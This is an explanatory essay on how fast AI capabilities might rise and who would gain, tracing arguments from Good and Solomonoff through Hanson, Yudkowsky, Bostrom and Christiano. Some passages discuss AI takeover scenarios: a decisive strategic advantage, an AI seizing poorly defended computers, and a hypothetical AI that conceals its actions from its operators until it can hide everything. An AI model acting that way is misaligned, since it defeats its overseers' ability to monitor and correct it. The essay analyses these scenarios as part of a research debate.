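# How fast AI capabilities rise and who gains from them: the debate over transformative AI

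## What is meant by the speed and the distribution of AI gains

Transformative AI is AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. For decades, people mainly argued about whether anyone could build it. Much of the debate now concerns the period around its arrival: how quickly AI systems would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, which companies and governments would hold those systems, and who would receive the income from them. Researchers use "fast", "slow" and even "human-level" in several incompatible senses, so two people can disagree about a "slow takeoff" while expecting much the same future.

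### Transformative AI and AGI

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, originally defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed test, which an AI technology passes by meeting any one of three conditions. The first is that it can do all the work of human scientists in developing another technology that then drives such a transition. The second is that it can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of the world's wages. The third is that it is a technology with AI at its core, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, and becomes the main driver of the transition.

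Not everyone uses that threshold. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* notes that some writers use the term for changes on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker for which Karnofsky was writing, published a note clarifying that it meant something far larger than what people usually call a "4th industrial revolution". Economists tend to prefer a numerical threshold. In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal set it at productivity growth of at least three to five times its historical average (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

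Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at most intellectual work. Here too, writers set different standards. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, collects the rival definitions. Language models drafted most of its text, and the researchers then checked it. OpenAI's charter describes systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. A much stricter standard requires AI to match or beat the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. In 2025, a group led by Dan Hendrycks proposed scoring systems on ten domains of human cognition. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent.

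AGI refers to what a system can do, while transformative AI refers to its effect on the world. An AI could be transformative without being AGI. Karnofsky's example is a system that lacks many ordinary human abilities but can read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up technological development enormously. A company could also have AGI in its laboratory for some time before much changed outside.

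### When, how fast and how smoothly

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level, and the date depends heavily on which level is chosen. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and an even chance that labour would be fully automated by 2116. Some of that 69-year gap reflects the time it would take to put the machines to work, but some probably comes from how the questions were worded, because a machine that is better at every task should be able to do every job.

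Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. How long it lasts is a separate question from when it starts. Someone can expect AGI within three years and then a long, gradual takeoff, or expect no AGI for forty years and then a takeoff of a few months.

Progress is continuous if it stays on its earlier trend or speeds up smoothly, and discontinuous if it suddenly jumps far ahead of that trend. Continuous progress can also be fast. Suppose a measure of AI ability rises 16-fold, which is four doublings. The rise takes four years at one doubling a year, but only one year at one doubling a quarter. Both curves are smooth, and an observer who had seen the first doubling could have predicted the other three. However, a government that needs two years to pass a law could pass one during the slower rise but not during the faster one.

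The inputs to AI are growing exponentially, according to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026). They multiply three yearly growth rates: about 1.5-fold for computing power per dollar, 2.5-fold for spending on hardware, and threefold for the efficiency of algorithms. They round the product down to tenfold growth a year in "effective compute", or a doubling roughly every three and a half months. The effect on AI's abilities is much less certain. If each further step in ability requires ten times more effective compute, ability rises one step a year and progress looks steady. If ability grows in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially. Genewein and colleagues consider both outcomes possible, along with anything in between.

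### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity that grows exponentially has a constant doubling time, while one that grows hyperbolically doubles faster as it gets larger. Suppose two quantities start at 1 and take four years to double for the first time. The exponential one keeps doubling every four years, while each doubling of the hyperbolic one takes half as long as the last.

| Level reached | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth |
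|---|---|---|
| 2 | year 4 | year 4 |
| 4 | year 8 | year 6 |
| 8 | year 12 | year 7 |
| 16 | year 16 | year 7.5 |
| 32 | year 20 | year 7.75 |

On the hyperbolic path, infinitely many doublings occur before year 8. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, which is where the term "technological singularity" comes from. No physical quantity becomes infinite. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to slow growth well before that point, bending the curve into an S, but nobody knows when those frictions would start to slow AI research. The usual reason for expecting hyperbolic growth is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones.

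In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises in proportion to size, so there is no moment at which slow growth turns into fast growth. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) makes this point about economic history. If AI progress took this shape, any date for the "start" of takeoff would depend on a chosen threshold.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a path between the two, doubly exponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking but the quantity remains finite at every date. A shrinking doubling time therefore does not by itself imply a singularity. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, whom many people associate with the singularity, expected this milder pattern and doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

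The same paper explains why economists regard exponential growth as a "knife-edge" case. In a simple model, a quantity's yearly increase is proportional to its size raised to some power. Growth is exponential only if that power is exactly 1. A higher power gives hyperbolic growth, a lower one gives growth whose doubling time lengthens, and there is no obvious reason for the power to be exactly 1. But some trends have stayed close to exponential for a long time. Genewein and colleagues report that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Over a short period, powers slightly above and slightly below 1 produce similar growth curves, so a few years of steady doubling in AI are weak evidence about the shape of growth over the next ten.

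### Three ways to measure speed

The most direct measure of speed is the calendar time between two levels of AI ability. According to the catalogue *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from a roughly human-level system to one vastly more intelligent than all of humanity combined. He calls this takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes, hours or days.

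A current example comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses the group's estimate of 1.5 years from the "Automated Coder", an AI that fully automates software engineering, to an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The estimate assumes "full speed", which means no regulation and a laboratory's usual division of its computing power. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same estimate and specifies that half of the computing power goes to capability research and 5 percent to safety. Because both papers rely on the same estimate, they do not confirm each other. The estimate also does not fit neatly into Bostrom's "moderate" category, because his period ends at a much higher level of ability.

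Another approach is to look for a change in the trend. Katja Grace, who studies the history of technological progress, measures a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate. If an ability had been doubling every year and a new system was 16 times better than the last one, the jump would equal about four years of progress. Choosing the trend is difficult. Technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so a forecaster who extrapolated from the eighteenth would have missed the industrial revolution, even if it felt gradual to the people living through it.

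A trend can also steepen without a jump. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* supposes that AI can do all the intellectual work in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics by 2028, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. In the view usually called fast, AI software improves beyond recognition within months while physical technology hardly changes, and then centuries' worth of inventions follow in months, weeks or days. In the view called slow, the feedback loop needs automated factories and laboratories as well as software, and takes some years. Many sceptics expect a modest speed-up or none.

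The remaining measure is the growth of world output. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a four-year doubling would require growth of about 19 percent a year. Statisticians already measure output, and using it avoids having to decide what counts as "human-level". But output reflects AI progress only once it affects the economy, so an extremely fast improvement inside one company's data centres might not appear in the figures until it was over.

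### Capability and diffusion

Diffusion is the spread of an existing capability into use by firms, governments and people. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it is used in widely available products, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could therefore both be right.

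People disagree about how long the lags will be. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, summarise an argument by the economist Ben Jones that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would hold back innovation even with unlimited machine intelligence. People who expect quick diffusion reply that software spreads over the internet almost instantly, and that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. This reply is not strong on its own, because signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a factory around it. A better reply is that very capable systems might solve their own deployment problems. Current adoption figures can hardly settle whether this will happen, because today's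 systems cannot yet do it.

AI capabilities can grow quickly or slowly, and either pace can occur with fast or slow diffusion. Some researchers worry especially about fast progress with slow diffusion, because outsiders would see little of what the laboratories had until the laboratories chose to release it. Modest progress with fast diffusion could still change the economy a great deal.

### The dispute over "slow" and "fast"

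Bostrom's slow takeoff lasts for decades at least, while Christiano's is far shorter, although people disagree about how short. One commenter recalled him meaning something like the industrial revolution at a hundred times the speed, which would take about a year and a half. Another thought he meant five to ten years. Both were commenting on the post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, which objects to the term because Christiano uses "slow" to mean smooth, and most listeners will think it means there is more time.

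A smooth takeoff, in which each generation of AI already helps to build the next, might even reach superintelligence sooner than one in which AI contributes little to AI research until a sudden breakthrough near the end. The post expects this only weakly. It recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead, accepts "soft" and "hard", and rejects "continuous" and "discontinuous" because they have too many syllables for people to keep using them.

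Several replies found the new words little better, because "smooth" still sounds gentle, as if ordinary people would have time to notice and react. It also leaves out duration, which some commenters cared about most. One of them imagined that superintelligence needs only scale, but a training run of about 10³⁴ arithmetic operations, while the first transformative system needs about a third as many. Both systems would be a long way off but only a year apart, and the curve would have no jump, so the takeoff would be late, short and smooth. Another commenter noted that "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another, and preferred to give the length of time between a named starting point and end point. This seems the soundest practice, although the points chosen are often vague.

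A further reply replaced both pairs of terms with a distinction between takeoff concentrated in a single project, company or country and takeoff distributed across many. On this view, much of the interest in speed is really an interest in power.

### Who holds the systems and who receives the benefits

Distribution covers both who holds the most capable systems and who receives the income and other benefits from them. The answers can differ. A single company could own the best AI in the world while a government taxes its profits and pays every citizen a share, or dozens of companies could run equally good systems while nearly all of the income goes to the owners of chips and data centres. "Holding" a system is also ambiguous, because one company may train a model, others may sell access to it, and a government may have the legal power to switch it off. Brynjolfsson and colleagues separate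 the two questions, listing income distribution and decision-making power as different items among their nine challenges for economists.

A generous distribution of income from AI could be fragile if only a few people controlled the technology. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) accepts that the output of a fully automated economy could in principle be shared widely, even with people whose work was no longer needed. He worries that those people's incomes would depend on the decisions of whoever controlled the technology, and that they would have little bargaining power if someone later wanted to change the arrangement.

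Speed also determines how much a lead matters. If a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons, as Planned Obsolescence supposes on the fast view, the leading country probably gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it can dominate all the others. If automated research speeds up science only modestly, the same six-month lead gives it very little advantage.

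## 1965 to 2014: the first arguments for a sudden rise, and the first reply

### Good's argument of 1965

In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that machines, once they could think at all, would probably soon outstrip human beings, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, credits the British statistician I. J. Good with describing, in 1959, a specific mechanism by which this could happen quickly. The version that later writers quote comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It is a short passage in a paper of some fifty pages, most of which concern how brains and machines might represent meaning and recall information. The argument has four steps:

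1. An ultraintelligent machine is a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Steps 1 and 2 do imply that the machine would be a better designer than any person. But step 3 also requires it to design something better than itself. The machine is more able than its human designers were, but its task is also harder, because it has to improve on a better machine than they did.

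Good also compared the machine with individual people, but large teams design computers. A machine that outdid any single engineer might still contribute less than the thousands of engineers already at work.

Even if the machine does build a better one, a single improvement is not an explosion. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good left it implicit that the process repeats. Each improvement also has to make the next one easy enough. Suppose each machine works 10 percent faster as a designer than the one before, and the first redesign takes a year. If every redesign needs 5 percent more work than the last, each takes slightly less time, and any number of them will fit into 22 years. If every redesign needs 20 percent more work, each takes about 9 percent longer than the one before. Improvement then continues but keeps slowing, so it is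 not an explosion. Good's premises do not establish which of these cases is closer to the truth.

Good believed that people should hurry to build such a machine. His paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on its early construction. Later retellings often omit this claim and his proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Gizmodo's *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We Ever Invent* includes both. *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a 1993 essay by the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, quotes Good's forecast that such a machine would probably exist before the end of the twentieth century.

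### Solomonoff's model of 1985

Twenty years later Ray Solomonoff, a physicist by training who worked on the theory of machine learning, quantified the loop. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) listed a series of milestones and distinguished two levels that Good had treated as one. The first is a machine that solves problems about as well as a person in fields such as mathematics and science. The second is a machine, or a collection of machines, with the capacity of the whole community of computer scientists, which he took to be at most several thousand creative people. He expected the second about ten years after the first, mainly through building ten thousand copies of the original machine as hardware became cheaper.

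His model starts at the point where artificial researchers begin to add to the human community, and it has two equations:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Here c is the size of the research community, human and artificial together, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. The first equation means that the community grows faster when people spend more or when computing gets cheaper. The second means that computing power per dollar improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set A at about 0.173 so that a community of constant size would double computing power per dollar every four years, roughly the pace he observed in 1985.

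Combining the two gives dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. The c² term makes growth hyperbolic, so for any positive level of spending, c reaches infinity at a finite date. Solomonoff put that date 4.62 years away if annual spending would buy the equivalent of the entire human community at the starting price. At a tenth of that spending it is 11.11 years away, and at a hundredth, 21.51 years. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the loop.

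He then used the model to estimate dates. Hardware with the power of a human brain cost perhaps $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion. By 2025, after forty years of falling prices, they would cost $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to the "infinity point" about 11 years later, in the mid-2030s.

Ord gives a simpler version in which the artificial researchers run on the very chips they improve. Suppose the first doubling of chip speed takes them two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on:

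2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

This is hyperbolic growth again, with infinitely many doublings before year 4.

Several of the assumptions behind this sum are false. It assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of research, but each doubling of chip performance has needed more researchers and more money than the one before. If each doubling needed twice as much work as the last, the extra work would exactly cancel the extra speed, and every doubling would take two years. The sum also assumes that only thinking takes time, but new chips need new factories and equipment, and someone has to run the experiments. If these steps meant that no doubling could take less than six months, the doublings would take 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 years and so on. Chip speed would then quadruple every year but never reach infinity. Ord has worked out exactly how quickly the time per loop must shrink for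 a model to reach infinity. Physical laws also limit how fast any chip can be.

Solomonoff knew that his infinity was unreal, and wrote that infinities in science usually mark the point where the equations stop being valid. He identified the fall in computing costs as the weakest part of his model. That fall had depended on a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and for technologies that nobody had yet discovered he had only "a faith based on performance of the past". He still thought the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. This more modest claim could be right even if the model broke down well before infinity. He suggested that a community a hundred times larger might produce as much in a single year as the previous century had, from relativity and aeroplanes to lasers and digital computers.

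Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who wrote extensively about self-improving machines, later argued for such a loop by imagining minds that run a million times faster than human ones. They would live through the centuries between Socrates and Turing in about 21 hours. He asked whether anyone would still expect them to need a year and a half to produce the next generation of chips. A year and a half of human thinking would take them about 47 seconds. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which quotes the passage, accepts the general point but adds that other inputs would become the main constraint long before minds reached that speed. Minds that fast would spend most of their time waiting for factories. The thought experiment is therefore good evidence that the old doubling time would not last, but it does little to show what the new one would be.

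### The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Solomonoff's equations contain a single research community with a single budget, so they cannot show one group falling behind another. In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about a world with many competitors in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, along with a later debate and summary. "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly.

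Yudkowsky expected one project's system to improve itself past everyone else in anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting. He argued that technology had progressed steadily because the human brains improving it had stayed much the same. An AI that redesigned itself would be changing its own ability to design. Growth should then either peter out or explode, because only a very exact law of diminishing returns would keep it at a moderate pace. He also saw a hint of a threshold in human evolution, since fairly small changes to an ape's brain had produced a species that took over the planet.

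The argument about diminishing returns gives good reason to doubt that progress would continue exactly as before, but it does not show that an explosion is more likely than a fizzle. Good's argument left the same gap. The comparison with apes is meant to fill it, but it is a single case, and evolution was not directed at producing technology.

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself, use each new version to build the next, and start selling only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success. He wrote that no more than three such "storms" of mutual improvement in all of history had been large enough to substantially change the growth rate of the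 world economy.

Hanson then looked for the real company that had come closest, and chose Douglas Engelbart's research group. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the group could demonstrate a mouse, hypertext, networked computers and video conferencing. Engelbart had understood what computers could be used for earlier than almost anyone, and he had a skilled team. Yet the tools do not seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the group broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because effective tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

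Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop had been too weak. He thought such cases differ in how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself further or change its own structure. A better mouse helps a programmer a little but doesn't change the programmer's brain. Hanson answered that he was not sure he understood this factor and did not see why AIs would build on their own successes any more than human teams with good tools do.

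Engelbart's case therefore counts against the idea that tools which improve tools are enough for a takeover. It is weaker evidence about a system that could do all of the research itself, because nobody had ever tested one.

### Hanson's growth periods

Hanson based his own forecast on economic history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. He found that the estimates were described well by three periods of exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. In each period world output grew by a factor of a few hundred, and the growth rate was roughly a hundred times that of the period before. In a later essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, he put industrial growth at about sixty times the farming rate and argued that the move from farming to industry was still incomplete.

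| Period | Time for world output to double | Speed-up over the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 250,000 years | n/a |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 280 times |
| Industry, over the last century | about 15 years | about 60 times |
| Industry, once the transition is complete | about 6 years | about 150 times |

If another period begins with a similar speed-up, output would take between two weeks (six years divided by 150) and three months (fifteen years divided by 60) to double. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson expects a change of this kind within a century or so. The change would take less than five years, and afterwards the economy would double at least once a month. At one doubling a month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

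The forecast rests on thin evidence. The claim that "transitions usually speed growth up about a hundredfold" is a generalisation from only two transitions between the three periods. Hanson acknowledged that the figures for early periods are also very uncertain. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a researcher who had built his own statistical model of long-run growth remarked that the data are so bad that advanced mathematics may give no more insight than a verbal argument. A smooth hyperbolic curve with no separate periods is another way to describe the same history. Hanson was cautious, and wrote in 2000 that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new period. *A note on historical economic growth* quotes his conclusion with its two conditions, that the model of separate periods is worth taking seriously and that the next transition resembles the earlier ones.

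### Speed and concentration

Hanson and Yudkowsky were closer on the length of the transition than their reputations as the slow and fast sides of the debate suggest. Hanson predicted a transition within five years to monthly doubling, and Yudkowsky's range ran up to a few years. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson as expecting a gradual change over decades or centuries, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. That fairly describes how he thought inventions accumulate, but it leaves out his five-year prediction.

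Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed much more about who would end up ahead. Yudkowsky imagined one system far ahead of the rest of the world, while Hanson imagined many firms that each improved some part of the technology and traded the results, so that the whole economy accelerated. He also thought the first human-level machines would probably be copies of human brains running on computers, which many companies could use as workers.

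Early in the debate, Hanson listed the factors that decide how far the best competitor pulls ahead. A lead tends to be large if quality depends on a few crucial design choices, if earlier wins help a firm win again, or if the first to arrive can seize a valuable resource and defend it with little effort. It tends to be small if firms buy inputs from one another, because suppliers then share in the winner's gains. Leaked information also narrows the gap, especially when competitors use the same standards and can easily understand what they learn. A market with many niches narrows it too, because several firms can survive.

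Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list once Hanson reworded a sentence about what makes an AI "friendly", but he added others that supported the opposite conclusion. Competitors with very different designs would learn less from each other, and groups with conflicting values would be less willing to share than Engelbart had been with his fellow scientists. An AI might also take over poorly defended computers across the internet and defend them against other AIs.

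Hanson and Yudkowsky largely shared a theory of what makes leads large, but disagreed about the relevant facts. Hanson expected small leads, based on history. The ancestors of today's living things seem to have wiped out every other form of life on Earth, but the inventors of farming and industry did not displace their rivals nearly as completely. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily, partly because people shared more standards, and he expected this to continue. Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI would have more in common with the first human brains than with the first factories.

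### Bostrom's formula and his three kinds of takeoff

Bostrom gave Yudkowsky's side its most systematic form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He described the speed of improvement with a formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of adequate-quality effort that goes into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If a research team doubles its effort and the work becomes no harder, the system improves twice as fast.

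At first, people supply nearly all of the optimisation power. Bostrom called the point at which the system itself begins to supply most of it the "crossover". Suppose that, after the crossover, optimisation power rises in proportion to the system's intelligence. What happens next depends entirely on recalcitrance:

| As the system becomes more intelligent, recalcitrance … | Intelligence then … |
|---|---|
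| rises faster than intelligence | keeps improving, but more and more slowly |
| rises in proportion to intelligence | improves by the same amount each year |
| stays the same | grows exponentially |
| falls in inverse proportion to intelligence | grows hyperbolically |

We can therefore use the formula to state the premise that Good left out, but it is not evidence that the premise is true. Nobody knows which row of the table is right. Intelligence also has no agreed unit, so it is hard even to say what it would mean for recalcitrance to rise "in proportion" to it.

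Bostrom gave reasons to expect low recalcitrance. One was a hardware overhang, meaning that the world might already have far more computing power than the first human-level program needed, so the program could immediately run faster or in many copies. Vinge had expected something similar, because he thought the software would take a lot of trial and error and would arrive only after very powerful hardware. Another reason Bostrom gave was a content overhang, a large store of human writing that a system could absorb as soon as it learned to read well.

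One participant in the online reading group *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics* found this part of the case weak. He argued that both overhangs had probably been used up already, and that each could give a boost only once. Better hardware helps all software, not just AI. The argument then depends on a huge increase in optimisation power, first because a promising project attracts more people and money, and later because the system does the work itself. That increase would be largest for a project that began with a handful of people in a basement. A government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would start with enormous resources and so have much less room to grow. This is a good objection to the argument about the early part of the rise, but it does not address what happens after the crossover.

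Bostrom considered fast (minutes to days) and moderate (months or years) takeoffs more likely than slow ones (decades or more). A slow takeoff would give governments time to negotiate treaties and correct their mistakes. In a takeoff of a few days, hardly anyone would have time to act, so the outcome would depend on preparations already in place.

### From a fast takeoff to a decisive strategic advantage

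Bostrom argued that the longer a takeoff lasts, the more likely it is that several projects will go through it at the same time. When several countries have pursued the same strategic technology, such as nuclear weapons or long-range rockets, the gaps between them have typically been months to several years. If a takeoff lasts days, the leading project will probably finish before the second has begun. If it lasts decades, a gap of a year or two is small, and several projects will be partway through at once. A moderate takeoff could produce either outcome.

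Bostrom argued that if one project had a superintelligent system while its rivals still had roughly human-level ones, even for a few months, it could gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it to stop competing projects. The result could be what he called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making body at the highest level.

This last step needs its own defence, because being far more intelligent does not guarantee control. Readers of the book pointed to the Spanish conquests in the Americas, in which Cortés and Pizarro each overcame an empire with a few hundred men. Others answered that the Spaniards had also taken rulers hostage and brought diseases to which the local people had no immunity. The conquests show that a small group can win against enormous odds, but not how much better technology contributed.

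### Why Hanson expected leads to leak away

Hanson objected to a step in the argument that comes before any question of conquest. He thought it implausible that a small team with a tiny share of the world's resources would discover a big innovation in software architecture and, with its AI, quickly pull ahead of everyone. He described this "local explosion" in *The Age of Em*, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*.

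He replied to Bostrom in 2014 that such a project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world put together. The rest of the world is also trying to write better software, and it sells many of its improvements, so each firm can build on what the others have found. If better software makes it easier to write still better software, outsiders benefit almost as much as the project does. The project could keep its discoveries secret, but it would then lose the revenue it needed to grow.

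This reply depends on Hanson's view that intelligence is a name for being good at many mental tasks, which requires thousands of well-made components and so can't be improved in just one place. He had worked as an AI researcher for nine years and had never seen one reasonable choice of architecture do hugely better than another. If he is right, no project could find enough improvements alone. But if one general method can raise performance on most tasks at once, a single discovery could matter far more than he allowed. He did see how copies of human brains might bring a sudden gain, because a copy that almost works is of little use.

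How fast discoveries leak matters as much as whether they leak. Suppose rivals can copy everything the leader does, but only after six months. If AI ability doubles once a year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rivals. If it doubles every month, the pace Hanson expected for the whole economy, the same delay puts the leader 64 times ahead. Leads would then stay small only if copying sped up too. Rivals might manage this if they could buy the leader's systems and use them to catch up, but it would be much harder if the leader kept its best system for its own research.

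## 2018 to 2021: the case for gradual change and the objections to it

### Christiano's definition of slow takeoff

Hanson had expected the copying of human brains to come first, but by 2018 machine learning had advanced much faster. The case for gradual change had to be adapted to the new technology, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* credits Paul Christiano with adapting it. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) predicted a slow takeoff, which he defined as one where world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year one. World output now takes about 25 years to double, so even this "slow" takeoff would be far faster than any growth on record.

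The word "complete" matters because when output doubles in one year, it has normally at least doubled over the four years ending on the same day. The prediction therefore rules something out only if the four-year doubling must finish before the one-year doubling begins. On this reading, Christiano expected several years of growth averaging about 19 percent before growth reached 100 percent. He contrasted this with a fast takeoff, in which growth would jump from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without a period of growth near 30 percent.

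Christiano thought the two sides mostly disagreed about the years before superintelligence. He expected very powerful AI to arrive years before incredibly powerful AI, so the world would already be changing in strange ways when the most powerful systems appeared. People who expected a fast takeoff imagined those systems arriving in a world much like that of 2018.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that a definition based on output can misclassify a smooth rise in AI. Suppose AI produces 2 percent of world output, and AI's output grows tenfold every year while the rest grows by 3 percent. Total output rises by about 21 percent in the first year and about 150 percent in the second. Output has then doubled within a year with no complete four-year doubling before it, so the takeoff would count as fast under Christiano's definition, even though AI's output grew at a constant rate.

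### The argument from slightly worse systems

Christiano's main argument has two premises. The first is that a slightly worse version of a powerful system is easier to build than the system itself, so somebody will build it first. The second is that the slightly worse version would already have nearly as large an effect on economic growth and military power.

He supported the argument with an example about investment. If a company could raise $10 billion to train a system capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier somebody could probably have raised $5 billion to train one that would only transform it, and made enormous profits in the meantime. If investors keep taking such opportunities, somebody will build the intermediate systems first. The owner of the final system would also have a smaller lead, because rivals would already have money and weapons from the previous step.

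Yudkowsky commented on the essay section by section in September 2021, and Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) contains his comments and the conversation that followed. He accepted that precursors always exist, but denied that their effects must be proportional to their technology. He argued that a program with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas need not have 95 percent of the final program's ability, and that 95 percent of the ability need not produce 95 percent of the effect. His example was an AI that wants to act against its operators. It has good reason to behave well and wait while it can hide only 95 percent of what it does, so a small gain in ability that let it hide everything would completely change its behaviour.

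He also doubted that intermediate systems would show up in economic statistics. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would save little time, because trials and approvals take much longer. Immigration laws would remain in place even if translation software were flawless. He therefore expected world output to keep growing at about 5 percent a year until an AI powerful enough to ignore regulators ended the world abruptly. Christiano answered that existing AI was slow to deploy and very powerful AI would be fast to deploy, so systems in between would take an intermediate amount of time.

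Yudkowsky's point about regulation is a good reason to distrust output as a measure of AI progress, but it is much weaker evidence that AI's abilities would jump. The example of the hidden AI is a more serious objection, because smooth progress would give no warning of it. However, the example assumes that the system has aims of its own and can judge its chances of being caught.

Yudkowsky also asked where one could find the earlier company that had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10 percent of Amazon's stock-market value, or the currency that preceded Bitcoin by a year and carried a tenth of its transactions. These examples concern how success is divided among competitors, whereas Christiano's argument concerns a technology's total effect. Online shopping as a whole could grow gradually while one company took most of the sales. Yudkowsky partly conceded this when he wrote that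 whole industries do sometimes make money on the way to their final achievement. His examples still matter for the question of who gains from AI, because total ability could rise smoothly while a single company ended up far ahead of a rival whose technology was almost as good.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Christiano considered the rise of humans the best argument against his view. Human brains are about three times as large as those of chimpanzees and otherwise similar, yet only humans build nuclear power stations. If the gap between the final AGI and a slightly worse one were like the gap between a person and a chimpanzee, the worse one would be almost useless, and progress would look like a jump.

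Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. It selects for the survival and reproduction of individuals, and an animal gains little from passing knowledge on to the next generation. In the passage that *Continuing the takeoffs debate* discusses, he argued that evolution produces continuous change on the measure it is optimising, but can produce very rapid change on other measures. AI developers will be optimising for usefulness, so usefulness should improve more steadily.

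Yudkowsky answered that this explains evolution's path but doesn't show that AI's will be smoother. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, yet it got from an ape to a human quickly, so he argued that some fairly small change must improve performance in many fields at once. The brain that evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting other people turned out to be good enough for nuclear physics. AI researchers might find a similar change without first spending years with a system that was 95 percent as general.

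A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* accepts that simple changes would probably have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. For the commenter, the remaining question is whether human designers would overlook changes of that kind. If thousands of well-paid people are looking for anything that makes AI more useful, they will probably find a simple improvement while their systems are still weak, and its first effects will be modest. But they could miss an improvement for a long time if it looks useless until several parts are in place.

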